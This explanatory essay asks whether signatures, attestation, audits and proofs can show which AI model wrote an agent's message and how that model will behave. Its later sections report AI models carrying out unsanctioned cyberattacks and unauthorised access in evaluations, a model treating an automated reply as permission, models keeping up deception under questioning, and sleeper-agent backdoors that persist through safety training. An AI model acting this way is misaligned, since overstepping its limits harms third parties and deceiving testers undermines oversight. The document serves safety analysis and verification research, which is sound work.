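There is a case for binding the A-corp to every signature made with its key, even a thief's. The recipient can't distinguish a thief from a legitimate copy, while the A-corp can buy better hardware and monitor its own signatures. But a careful A-corp could lose all its assets, and a recipient who found a request suspicious would have little reason to ask about it. It would be fairer to bind the A-corp until it reports the theft, except towards recipients who should have realised something was wrong. A court would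 then need independent evidence of when each signature was made.

### If the recipient has to decide first

Acme's recipient must send its dataset before it gets anything back. With a registry, it could look up who owns the A-corp and whether this copy has authority to make the deal, but there would still be a 2% chance that the copy is one of the 20 hijacked ones.

The recipient might accept that risk if it could count on compensation. Suppose each customer's dataset is worth $50,000 and the A-corp has $100,000. If one hijacked copy keeps one dataset, the A-corp can pay in full. If all 20 hijacked copies each keep a different customer's dataset, the claims total $1 million and each customer gets $5,000. A 2% chance of being cheated then costs the recipient $900 on average before legal fees, compared with $1,000 if there were no compensation.

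Owners would normally lose no more than their stake in the A-corp. Arbel and colleagues favour this limit partly because it would encourage people to register. Courts could make an owner pay more if the owner had been careless or had left the A-corp with too little money, and the proposal allows for stricter liability if experience shows it is needed. Arbel and colleagues also expect businesses to refuse large deals with A-corps that seem unable to cover the damage.

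To judge that, a recipient would have to know what the A-corp owns and what its other copies have already promised. The proposed registry records owners, keys and permissions, but not outstanding promises. A deposit held by a third party for this one exchange would protect the recipient better, because the other 19 customers couldn't claim it.

Compensation is also a poor substitute for prevention when the harm is irreversible. If a hospital sends patient records to a hijacked copy, it can't get them back, even if it's clear who owes damages. The hospital therefore has good reason to insist on a separate key for each copy, and to ask what that copy is running before sending anything.

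## Can a signature show which model wrote the message?

Suppose Acme adds the line "Written by model M" to its message about the dataset. M has done well in published tests, so the recipient would be more willing to send its data if M wrote the promise. The signature covers the new line and passes the check. But Acme can sign that line whatever model it runs, so the recipient has learned only that someone with Acme's key made the claim.

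*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a more detailed version of the same claim. The company that runs a model signs a record for every output. The record contains hashes of the prompt, the output and the model's weights, along with the model's name and version, the time and a nonce. The company then can't easily deny that it returned this output for this prompt. But it fills in the weight hash itself, so the signature is still valid if the company runs a cheap model and enters the hash of an expensive one.

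Sharif lists silent replacement of a model among the threats the scheme addresses. The draft, which expired on 2 October 2026, has a field for hardware evidence in each deployment record, and that evidence could help show which model ran. But the full audit procedure has no step for checking it, and for everyday use the draft makes comparing the weight hash with known values optional. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a paper on proving which model a provider has run, dismisses a signed receipt as "a statement by the party whose cheating we want to detect".

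### Model substitution

Large models cost more to run than small ones, so a provider can save money by advertising one model and secretly running another. Cai, Shi and colleagues call this model substitution in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025). The substitute may be a smaller model from the same family, a different model, a fine-tuned variant, or a quantized copy, which stores the same weights less precisely to save memory and computing time. Some providers may substitute only when the advertised model is overloaded.

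In *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), Zhang, Jiang and colleagues looked for substitution at "shadow APIs", services that resell access to well-known models without documenting where they send requests. They found 17 such services in the code of 187 research papers. They then tested eight models at each of three services using LLMmap, which identifies a model from its answers to a fixed set of questions.

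In 11 of the 24 cases, the answers matched a different model from the one advertised. Two services that advertised GPT-5 returned answers most like those of GLM-4-9B, a small open model. On questions from a US medical exam, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.8% through Google's own service and about 37% through each of the three resellers.

The researchers caution that a match is evidence of which model is running but doesn't prove it. When they ran LLMmap on endpoints (web addresses that each serve one model) whose true model they knew, it wrongly flagged 3% of those serving the advertised model. At that rate, 24 such endpoints would produce fewer than one false alarm on average, so chance is a poor explanation for the 11 flagged. But all three services are dubious resellers, so the result doesn't show much about how often established providers substitute models.

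A substitute model can score almost as well as the real one on some tests and much worse on others. The model that one service called "GPT-4o-mini" resembled Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the real GPT-4o-mini scores 44.6% and Qwen2.5-7B scores 42.9%. The gap is larger in competition mathematics, where they score 14.4% and 3.3%.

### Testing a model from outside

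Quantized copies are particularly hard to detect. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish the outputs of four models from those of their quantized copies, and the classifiers were right about half the time, no better than chance. Similar classifiers had been about 98% accurate at telling different models apart. Asking a model for its name doesn't help, because a quantized copy gives the same name as the original and a hidden instruction can make a model claim to be another one.

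Newer audits use very simple questions. A language model asked for a random number will return some numbers more often than others, and which numbers these are differs between models. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) send five multiple-choice prompts to a suspect service 50 times each and compare the answer counts with 1,000 stored answers per prompt from a source they trust.

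For each prompt *j*, a standard statistical test gives a value *p*ⱼ, the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if both services gave answers with the same frequencies. The audit combines the five values into one:

- *T* = the average of tan[π(½ − *p*ⱼ)] over the five prompts
- combined *p* = ½ − arctan(*T*)/π

This formula gives a lot of weight to a single very small value. Suppose four prompts reveal nothing and have *p*ⱼ = 0.5, while the fifth has *p*ⱼ = 0.001. The first four each contribute 0 and the fifth contributes about 318, so *T* is about 64 and the combined *p* is about 0.005. The auditor flags anything at or below 0.05, so one revealing prompt out of five is enough to trigger a flag. In the tests, an audit of 250 requests cost between 0.3 and 4.8 US cents.

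A provider can also substitute another model for only some of the requests. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, present an audit called IRIS that can estimate how many. IRIS asks for random digits and strings and counts the responses that would be unusual for the advertised model. If *a* is the share of unusual responses from the genuine model, *q* the share from the substitute, and *f* the share the auditor observes, the estimated share of substituted requests is

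(*f* − *a*) / (*q* − *a*)

With illustrative values of *a* = 5%, *q* = 65% and *f* = 23%, the provider is substituting 30% of the requests.

| Audit | What the provider did in the test | Substitution detected | Honest service flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison of output samples, Cai and colleagues | Used a quantized copy for 20% of requests | About 5% | About 5% |
| LLMmap, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues | Used another model for all requests | 95% | 3% |
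| Comparison of output samples, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues | Used another model for all requests | 81% | 4.7% |
| Five prompts, Miao and colleagues | Used another model for all requests | Over 99.5% of verdicts correct, for four advertised models | Included in that figure |
| IRIS, Zhang, Zhang and Qin | Used another model for 30% of requests | 85% on average | 1.7% |

The tests used different models and different numbers of requests, so the rows aren't a fair ranking of the methods. The IRIS figures also cover only pairs of models that differ enough for the method to work.

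These audits would be awkward to use on Acme's agent. The comparison needs a trusted copy of the same model under the same settings, and Acme has given its model special instructions. When Miao and colleagues kept the model the same but changed its instructions or settings, their audit still often flagged it. With OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, it flagged every large change every time. An agent with a long list of instructions might well fail the audit even if it runs the stated model.

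It is also sometimes unclear what should count as a failure. IRIS flagged 14 of 15 pairs of providers that offered the same model, because of differences in quantization and low-level software. A customer who paid for the full-precision model would want to know about quantization but probably not about differences in low-level software.

A dishonest provider can also prepare for an audit. It could recognise a request for a random number and send it to the genuine model. Zhang, Zhang and Qin cite work showing that someone can fine-tune a weaker model to pass fingerprint tests.

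Even a perfect audit covers only the requests it tests. Acme could answer 250 test questions with M this morning and write its promise with a cheaper model this afternoon, using the same key for both. Cai and colleagues concluded in 2025 that no software method works reliably in all cases against a determined provider. The newer audits are much better at detecting complete replacement of a model, but they don't connect the model to a particular signed message. Evidence of that connection has to come from the machine that produced the message.

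### Remote attestation, step by step

Some processors have a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, whose contents the rest of the machine's software can't read or change. Remote attestation is a hardware-signed report of what software such a machine has loaded. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) describes the basic procedure, and *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) extends it to a model's weights. If Acme ran M on such a machine, a combined version could work like this:

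1. The chip maker gives the processor a secret key and certifies the matching public key.
2. Acme loads its program into the protected area. The hardware calculates a hash of the program, called the measurement.
3. The program loads the weights and calculates a hash of them too.
4. The program generates a new key pair for signing messages. The private key never leaves the protected area.
5. The recipient sends a fresh random number. The hardware signs a report that contains the measurement, the weight hash, the new public key and the random number.
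6. The recipient checks the report's signature against the chip maker's certificate and makes sure that the random number is the one it sent. It then compares the measurement and the weight hash with the values it expects.
7. The program signs M's message with the new private key, and the recipient checks it with the public key from the report.

In Lampson's terms, the report is the hardware's statement that the new key "speaks for" this program with these weights. The random number prevents Acme from reusing a report made before it replaced the model. The public key prevents Acme from passing on a genuine report from one machine while signing messages on another.

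In this design, the hardware measures the program, and the program measures the weights. A program could be written to load a cheap model and report the hash of M, and the hardware would still measure that program accurately. As *Attestable Audit* (2026) explains, the recipient can trust the reported weight hash only because it trusts the program's code. So even if the weights are secret, the program has to be open to inspection, and someone the recipient trusts has to have read it.

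Large models run mainly on graphics processors (GPUs), so the protection has to cover those as well. *KNOX* (2026) describes a system that pairs a protected area on the main processor with a GPU that has its own attestation. Cai and colleagues measured the slowdown on one Nvidia H100 GPU running Llama 3 8B, a model with eight billion weights. Protection reduced output per second by 2.9% with 64 simultaneous requests and by 15.4% with a single request, but commercial providers usually serve many customers at once.

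Adoption is therefore a bigger obstacle than speed. Providers have to buy suitable hardware and choose to offer reports, and someone has to publish the hashes that customers should expect. *FlashProve-Next* adds that GPU attestation doesn't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips.

### Did the model really write it?

The protected program must sign only what M produces. If it also signs text from Acme's other software, an employee could type the promise there and have it signed with the attested key.

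Acme could also tell M, "Repeat this sentence exactly: I will return the cleaned version tomorrow." M would then literally have written the message, but the recipient would learn nothing about what M would promise without that instruction. To make this detectable, *KNOX* links the weight hash to a hash of each input and output. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* also includes the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every request.

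A hash of the input doesn't reveal the input, so the recipient still needs Acme to disclose the text. The recipient can then hash the text and confirm that M received it. Acme may refuse if the input contains another customer's data, and the recipient would then have to rely on an auditor who is allowed to see it.

### When the program calls an outside model

Many agents use a program that sends text to a model provider over the internet and receives a reply, so the model's weights aren't on the agent's own machine. If Acme puts such a program in a protected area, the report covers the program but not the model that answers it.

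The recipient can then conclude that an unmodified program asked a certain provider for model M and signed what came back. If the provider substituted a cheaper model, Acme's report would look the same. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* proposes a protected relay between Acme and the provider. Customers can check the relay's software, but they still can't check which model runs on the provider's machine.

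To solve this, the provider has to issue an attestation report for its own model, and Acme's program has to check that report before accepting a reply. The recipient then relies on two programs and perhaps two chip makers. This solution also requires the provider's cooperation, which a small company like Acme may be unable to get.

### What a weight hash is worth

The hash of M's weights is a string of 64 letters and digits. It doesn't show whether M is good at cleaning data or easy to hijack. To find that out, the recipient needs test results for the weights with this hash.

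*Attestable Audit* proposes a way to test a model's weights without publishing them. An auditing program runs on its own protected machine with a GPU and scores the weights on, for example, resistance to prompt injection. A certificate then links the hash of the weights to the scores. If Acme's report shows the same hash, the recipient knows that the scores belong to the weights Acme has loaded.

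The match has to be exact. If Acme changes one weight, the hash changes, whether Acme was repairing a fault or adding a backdoor. A quantized copy also has a different hash and needs its own tests. Sharif suggests a signed record that links the copy to the original and lists how far each layer's weights have shifted. But even small shifts may be harmful, and Sharif cites research in which attackers added malicious behaviour to quantized models in 88.7% of attempts, undetected by the usual security checks.

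A hash is still somewhat useful when nobody has published tests. If the recipient has dealt with Acme's agent for months and saved the hash, it will notice when Acme replaces the model. The recipient can then send something less valuable until it has some experience with the new model.

### Physical attacks on the hardware

A trusted execution environment can fail to protect a program from the owner of the hardware, so Otsuka and colleagues overstate its security when they write that it protects even against the owner. In 2025, researchers published several attacks that need physical access to the server. They attached extra hardware between the processor and its memory, where they could observe or interfere with the encrypted data passing through. Some of these attacks recovered the secret keys used to sign attestation reports.

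Someone with such a key can sign a report for a program that never ran. The report would show the right measurement and the hash of M, and the recipient's checks would all pass. The chip maker can revoke a key once it learns of the theft, but an attacker has good reason to hide the theft.

This matters more here than in ordinary cloud computing. A company that rents a server wants protection from strangers, who seldom get into the data centre, but the recipient of Acme's message wants protection from Acme, which may have the server in its own office. The recipient could require Acme to use a large cloud company's machines, but it would then have to trust that company, and an ordinary report doesn't show where a machine is.

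Attestation still makes lying harder. Acme would need specialist skills and would have to tamper with a machine, rather than just type a false model name. Few companies would do that to cheat on a small order, though some might for a very valuable dataset.

### Proofs that don't depend on a chip

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it. Applied to a language model, it could show that certain weights produced a certain output, with no need for special hardware. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026) describes the usual arrangement:

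1. The provider publishes the model's architecture, *A*, which specifies the layers and how they connect. The weights, *W*, stay secret.
2. The provider also publishes a commitment, Com(*W*). This is a short value that fixes the weights without revealing them, so the provider can't change them later without detection.
3. A user sends a prompt, *x*. The provider returns an output, *y*, and a proof, *π*.
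4. The user runs Verify(*A*, *x*, *y*, Com(*W*), *π*), which returns accept or reject.

If the result is "accept", the user can conclude that some weights match the commitment and that the published architecture turns *x* into *y* when run with those weights. The user doesn't learn whether the weights are any good. *Hollow-LLM Attack* shows that weights can even make most of the computation trivial. As with a weight hash, someone still has to test the weights behind the commitment.

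These proofs are also slow. *FlashProve-Next* reports the proving time per GPU for FlashProve, the most efficient system its authors know of. It is about 71 to 93 times the time an ordinary eight-GPU server takes for prefill, the stage in which the model processes the prompt before answering. If prefill takes half a second, the proof takes roughly 36 to 47 seconds. That might be acceptable for one promise about a $50,000 dataset, but not for every message in a busy exchange.

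Rounding creates a further difficulty. Providers run models with low-precision decimal arithmetic because it is fast, but the proof systems use whole numbers, so they prove the output of a slightly different model. According to *FlashProve-Next*, the two versions can produce different outputs in long texts, or when two possible next words are almost equally likely. An honest provider then can't prove the output it sent.

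Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026) offer a much faster alternative in *TensorCommitments*. Their method ties each run of the model to a commitment that no longer matches if someone tampers with the computation. With Llama 2, it adds 0.97% to the provider's running time, and the verifier's work takes another 0.12%. They report up to 48% better robustness to tailored attacks than the best earlier method of its kind. This measured improvement is useful but gives weaker assurance than a proof.

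If M's weights are public, the recipient could run M to check, but Acme would have to disclose the full input and the random seed, the number that determines the model's random choices. Even then, the recipient can't expect identical text. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several providers of two small open models, with the random choices switched off, and never got exactly the text that their own copy produced. More tolerant methods compare the model's internal numbers, but an outsider can't use these methods or rerun the model if the weights are secret.

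### Weights computed from the private key

All these methods start with an existing model and try to connect it to a key. The first section mentioned the opposite approach, which is to compute the weights from the key. In *Internalising the Identity Primitive*, published in August 2026, Keisuke Suzuki does this in three steps:

1. A standard function called HKDF stretches the agent's 32-byte private key into a long series of random-looking bits, which become the weights.
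2. The agent records a hash of the weights on a blockchain, along with a zero-knowledge proof that they came from the key.
3. In every later cycle, the agent submits its new state with a signature and a proof that it used the committed weights. The blockchain rejects the update if either fails.

The network has only 416 weights (1,664 bytes) and turns five input numbers into five output numbers. It ran for 2.36 days on a test version of the Solana blockchain. The host computer had to resume the run twice, but the blockchain accepted every update. When Suzuki substituted a different network, the blockchain rejected it.

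This is stronger than a certificate that names a model. The recipient has to trust the cryptography and the software that implements it, but not a chip maker. However, the evidence comes from one small experiment in which Suzuki wrote both the attacks and the defence.

The method doesn't carry over to a trained language model, because with HKDF's random weights the model would produce gibberish.

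Acme also couldn't search for a key that happens to produce M's weights. There are only 2²⁵⁶ possible keys. Each of the 416 weights in Suzuki's network takes 15 bits from HKDF, so even that network has 2⁶²⁴⁰ possible sets of weights, and the keys can produce only a tiny fraction of them. For a model with billions of weights, the chance that any key produces the trained values is practically zero.

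Acme could use a key to generate the starting weights and then train the model. But the final weights would also depend on the training data and on every adjustment made during training, so a verifier would need a proof of the whole training run, which would take far more work than proving a single answer.

The method also makes the private key more valuable to a thief. Someone who steals an ordinary agent's key can sign as the agent but still needs a copy of its model to behave like it. In Suzuki's design, anyone with the 32-byte key and the public formula can recalculate every weight. Suzuki confirmed that two networks generated from the same key showed no difference in behavior and that networks from different keys behaved differently.

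The blockchain accepts only one next update after each state, so the original and the copy can't build two separate histories. But this doesn't establish which of the two is rightful. If the thief submits the next update first, that update becomes part of the agent's official history.

### Container and content

An April 2026 survey by Otsuka and colleagues argues that SPIFFE and every other current mechanism authenticate the container but not the content. By "container" they mean things like tokens, certificates and signed Agent Cards, and by "content" they mean the model's weights, its system prompt and the intent behind its next action.

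This describes most agents' credentials well. An access token shows what a server has authorised, whichever model uses it. SPIRE's check of a program's software image comes a little closer to showing what is running, since Acme could put the weights and the system prompt in that image. But Acme runs SPIRE on its own machines, so the recipient still has to trust Acme about the result.

"Every" is too strong, because weights and system prompts are bytes, and an attestation report can include hashes of both for the recipient to check. The hardware has weaknesses and few agents offer such reports, but the reports do measure the weights and prompts themselves. Intent can't be measured this way because no file contains it. Otsuka and colleagues recognise this difference when they say that a protected area guarantees the integrity of the code but not of the intent.

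The survey later states that an agent's credential "proves what model is running". This contradicts the survey's own thesis and is false for an ordinary certificate or token. The claim seems to refer to a credential that contains a hash of the model, since the survey goes on to describe a hijacked agent whose model hash still matches. It also discusses an identity framework that puts such a hash in an agent's identity document, so that any change to the model invalidates the document.

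Even then, the hash in the document only identifies the model that should be running. Acme could replace the weights and keep presenting the old document. Somebody has to measure the weights on the machine and compare the result with the hash, and the recipient needs a reason to trust that measurement. It would be fair to say that an attested report "proves what model is running", as long as the hardware is sound and the protected program runs the model itself.

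Suppose Acme provides a report from a genuine chip, the program is open source, and the hashes match M and its published instructions. The recipient can then be fairly confident that M wrote "I will return the cleaned version tomorrow." But hostile text could have hijacked M just before it wrote the promise. Both hashes would still match, because the hostile text changes neither the weights nor the published instructions.

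## Does knowing the model tell you how it will behave?

Suppose the recipient has perfect proof that model M wrote "I will return the cleaned version tomorrow." The chip is sound and the weights match the published ones. Before sending a $50,000 dataset, the recipient still wants to know how likely Acme's agent is to return it.

A language model calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text, and the software around it draws one at random. An agent's behaviour is therefore also a matter of probability. Write

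P(*a* | *W*, *C*, *H*, *T*)

for the probability that the agent takes action *a*. *W* stands for the weights, *C* for the instructions and settings, *H* for the history (everything the agent has read and done so far) and *T* for the tools it can use. Proof of the weights fixes *W*. An attestation report may also cover the standing instructions, which are part of *C*, but *H* changes with every message and Acme can add or remove tools at any time.

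Even the random draw depends on a setting called the temperature. Suppose M gives "return" a score of 2 and "keep" a score of 0. At temperature *τ*, the software picks "return" with probability e^(2/*τ*) / (e^(2/*τ*) + 1). With the same weights and text, this probability is 88% at a temperature of 1 and 98% at 0.5.

The recipient has to average over whatever it doesn't know. Suppose M returns data 99% of the time under honest instructions, and 5% of the time under an instruction to keep anything valuable. If the recipient thinks there is a 90% chance that Acme's instructions are honest, the overall chance of getting the data back is 0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 5%, or 89.6%. Proof of the weights establishes that M's 99% and 5% are the right figures to use, provided someone has measured them, but it doesn't affect the 90% estimate.

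### Cooperation games

Researchers often measure cooperation with the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. If both cooperate, each gets, say, 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each player scores more by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both score more if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

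Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, had nine language models play a single round, with ten samples per setting. When the prompt gave only the rules, eight of the nine defected essentially every time, while GPT-4o, the oldest, switched between the two choices. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which the even older models Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 cooperated more than people usually do. So a recipient who knows which model it is dealing with can predict its behavior much better than one who knows only that it is a language model.

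Differences between models can also persist when the wording changes. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), Llama-3.3-70B contributed generously to a shared fund, while o1-mini tended to hold back. Retelling the rules as a story about a community project didn't change this pattern, though the researchers ran the story version only once.

Other experiments found models more sensitive to how the prompt was written. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) reports that four models' cooperation rates in prisoner's dilemmas varied with the wording of the rules, the format of the model's assigned persona, and the way the prompt presented earlier rounds.

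A model's behaviour also depends on how its partner behaves. Singh (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, had models play many rounds against 240 standard strategies. The models were generous to cooperative partners, retaliated against defectors, and adjusted within a few rounds when a partner changed strategy. In the formula, the recipient's behaviour is part of *H*, so two customers could deal with the same weights under the same instructions and form opposite opinions of Acme.

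### When the partner is a copy

A recipient that also runs M has another reason to care about the weights. If two players always make the same choice, they each get 3 points if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. Evidential decision theorists think this is a good reason to cooperate, because your choice is evidence about your partner's. Causal decision theorists disagree, because your choice doesn't cause your partner's.

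Kundu and colleagues tested how models respond to this idea. They told each model how similar it was to its partner, on a scale from 0% to 100%:

| Model | Cooperation with no mention of similarity | Cooperation when told a similarity score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | About 0% | 0% at a score of 0%, rising to 100% by a score somewhere between 60% and 80% |
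| Claude Haiku 4.5 | About 0% | Peaks at 70% for a score of 80%, then falls to 0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | About 0% | 0% at every score |
| GPT-4o | Mixed | Mixed, rising slowly |

Adding one fact to the prompt switched six of the models from always defecting to always cooperating. GPT-5.4 mini tended to reason that its partner was a separate decision-maker it couldn't influence, so it defected even when told that the partner was 100% similar.

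Many of the other models treated the score, *b*, as the probability that the partner would make the same choice. With the payoffs above, cooperating then earns 3*b* points on average. What defecting earns depends on what the partner does when it doesn't match:

- If it defects anyway, defecting always earns 1 point, so cooperation pays when 3*b* > 1, or above 33%.
- If it does the opposite, defecting earns *b* + 5(1 − *b*), so cooperation pays only when *b* > 5/7, or above 71%.

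Kundu and colleagues found both assumptions in the models' reasoning, the first more often. A model told that its partner is 50% similar could reasonably cooperate under one assumption and defect under the other.

Proof that both sides run M is far from proof that they will make the same choices. Kundu and colleagues point out that an exact copy of an agent needs the same base model, quantization, surrounding software and instructions. A matching weight hash establishes only the first two. If Acme has told its copy to maximise profit and the recipient has told its copy to be fair, the two copies may behave very differently as partners.

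The models also needed little evidence to act as if they were similar. Gemini and Claude responded to scores that were random noise, and Gemini, Grok and Qwen cooperated even when told only that a score existed but was unavailable. Mallory can easily exploit an agent like that by sending it a made-up score and then defecting. Attestation would at least let the agent reject a false claim about the weights.

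The effect of meeting a "copy" can also change direction. In Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, two models each received 10 points in every one of 20 rounds and chose how many to put in a common pot. The researchers multiplied the pot by 1.6 and split it equally, so each point contributed earned the contributor only 0.8 back. They told some models that they were playing "another AI agent" and others, falsely, that they were playing themselves. The table shows how much the second message changed the average contribution per round when both players had the same instructions:

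| Model | First study, told to favour the common good | First study, told to favour itself | Second study, told to favour the common good | Second study, told to favour itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.25 | +2.98 | −0.47 | +0.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.44 | +3.25 | −0.26 | +0.53 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.10 | +1.96 | +0.35 | −0.47 |
| Qwen3 235B | −2.83 | +2.64 | −0.08 | −0.63 |

In the first study, models told to be selfish became more generous towards a supposed copy of themselves, while those told to be public-spirited became less generous. In the second, the researchers reworded the prompts, stopped asking for reasons and no longer reminded the models each round whom they were playing. Most of the effect disappeared, and some of what remained was not statistically significant.

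A third study used four real copies of each model. A public-spirited Claude Sonnet 4 contributed up to about 2.5 points more when it knew it was playing itself, the reverse of the first study. But this game had four players instead of two, so the results aren't directly comparable. Long and Teplica say they don't know why the models reacted as they did, and they warn against applying results from such a small game to real risks.

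### Unauthorised attacks by known models

A model has nothing at stake when it plays a game for points. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has tested more serious conduct. In September 2026 it published *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, a test of whether OpenAI's model would attack targets nobody had asked it to attack.

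AISI gave the model a cybersecurity evaluation in an environment simulated entirely by other language models, so nothing it did could reach a real system. AISI used a pre-release version and switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the filters meant to block this kind of activity, to see what the model would attempt without them.

Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* that Astra carried out a full attack on software projects outside the task in 29.2% of runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did, on a smaller set of tests.

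Someone deciding whether to give one of these models access to a sensitive system would want to know which model it is, since Astra's attack rate is more than four times Sol's. But Astra completed about 70% of its runs without a full attack, so even a verifier with perfect proof of Astra's weights couldn't predict whether the next run would include one.

Changing the instructions made an even bigger difference than changing the model. AISI took the ten scenarios most likely to trigger an attack and changed the instructions to say more plainly that anything not listed was out of scope. Full attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs (52%) to 4 of 49 (8%), which is still a lot for an attack that the instructions plainly rule out. Picking the worst scenarios can exaggerate a fall like this, because some of them may have had high rates by chance. But 8% is well below the 29.2% average for all scenarios,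 so chance is unlikely to explain the whole fall.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) adds that Astra often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval even after noting that the reply was probably automated.

AISI's main reservation is that Astra may have noticed it was in a simulation and behaved differently as a result. The filters were also switched off, so 29.2% isn't the rate to expect from the public version.

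OpenAI got the opposite ranking in its own tests. In realistic browsing and office tasks, it found Astra significantly less likely than Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions, such as unauthorised transactions. OpenAI has a commercial interest in that result, but it doesn't necessarily conflict with AISI's. One model can be more careful than another with a customer's files and less careful in a hacking exercise, so which is safer may depend on the task.

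Real incidents also show differences between models. In July 2026, while AISI was comparing two simulated networks using seven models in 122 runs, some of the agents acted against real people and organisations. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. The actions came from a few connected episodes, so they don't give a reliable rate for either model. eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* quotes Anthropic's reply that the "deliberately permissive conditions" didn't represent any of its production models.

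That same month Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity evaluations. Help Net Security explains that a misconfiguration had left a third party's test environment connected to the open internet. Anthropic had trained the models and was running the tests, so it knew more about the weights than an outsider could learn from any attestation report, yet it didn't prevent the break-ins. If the agents had signed every request with a certified Anthropic key, the three organisations would have known whom to contact afterwards.

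### What clean trials can show

If knowing the weights isn't enough to predict how M will behave, an auditor can put M in the relevant situation many times and count how often it returns the data. Suppose the auditor runs 300 simulated deals with M and Acme's instructions, and M returns the data every time.

This doesn't prove that the failure rate is zero. If M fails with probability *p* in each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* clean trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance drops to 5%:

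1. (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05
2. *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

| Clean trials | Exact 95% upper bound | 3/*n* |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 6% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

A model with a failure rate above 1% would have less than a 5% chance of passing all 300 of the auditor's trials. At a 1% failure rate, the recipient would lose $500 on average by sending a $50,000 dataset. If M fails once in the 300 trials, the upper bound on its failure rate rises from 1% to about 1.6%.

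The first row of the table shows why results from small experiments need caution. Kundu and colleagues took ten samples per setting, so a model that defected all ten times could still cooperate about a quarter of the time in that setting.

The trials also have to be different enough from one another. If the auditor runs ten scenarios 30 times each, and M either always or never fails in a given scenario, the 300 trials give no more information than ten, and the bound is 25.9% of scenarios.

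Most importantly, the bound applies only to situations like those in the trials. The auditor can't use 300 deals under Monday's instructions to predict what M will do under Tuesday's, or assume that the results carry over to a new version. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra has since succeeded GPT-6 Astra, so AISI's 29.2% shouldn't be taken as the newer model's rate.

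Auditors can also try to learn which changes in the situation affect a model's behaviour. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, varied 12 features of a model's environment and used a statistical model to estimate how much each one affected unsanctioned behaviour. Half were strategic, meaning they gave the model some reason to misbehave. Introducing the study in *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, AISI acknowledges a common criticism of earlier tests, that researchers had found alarming behaviour by deliberately searching for it. Such a search can show that a failure is possible, but not how often it would happen in ordinary use. For Acme's deal, the auditor would need to test ordinary deals to estimate a rate, and unusual ones to find where that estimate stops being reliable.

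### Behaviour that waits for a trigger

Even very many ordinary trials can miss a model that behaves badly only in response to a particular cue. In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues deliberately built such models and called them "sleeper agents". *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) describes how the models behaved normally until a trigger appeared in their input text, and then pursued a harmful goal.

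The researchers then tried to remove the behaviour with standard safety training, but it persisted. They also tried adversarial training, which provokes bad behaviour and then trains the model to avoid it. In some cases this taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so it looked safe in tests but still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared.

Suppose M has a trigger that appears in one deal in a million. The chance that 300 ordinary trials include it is about 0.03%, so M would almost certainly pass. The 1% bound would be correct for ordinary deals, where M's failure rate is tiny. But someone who knows the trigger can make M fail every time by putting it in every message. This is consistent with the formula P(*a* | *W*, *C*, *H*, *T*), because a few words in *H* can move the probability from almost 0 to almost 1 while *W* stays the same.

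Hubinger and colleagues planted the triggers themselves, so their experiment doesn't show that ordinary models have any. Later work makes it more plausible that an outsider could plant one. In October 2025 AISI, working with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, reported that creating a backdoor by poisoning a model's training data may be easier than researchers had believed. A developer could then unknowingly publish weights that contain a backdoor, and a hash would still correctly identify those weights.

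Asking the model isn't a reliable way to find out. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* also cites tests by Apollo Research in which an early version of Claude Opus 4 sometimes kept up a deception when the testers asked follow-up questions.

Proof of the weights becomes more useful once somebody has found the trigger. Every copy with the same hash has the same flaw, so a researcher who finds it in one copy can warn everyone who deals with M. Until then, the recipient has to worry most about cues that an auditor wouldn't think to include, and one of those could be the value of the dataset itself. The auditor could add convincing $50,000 decoys to its trials, but if M can distinguish them from the real dataset, it may return every decoy and still keep the real one.

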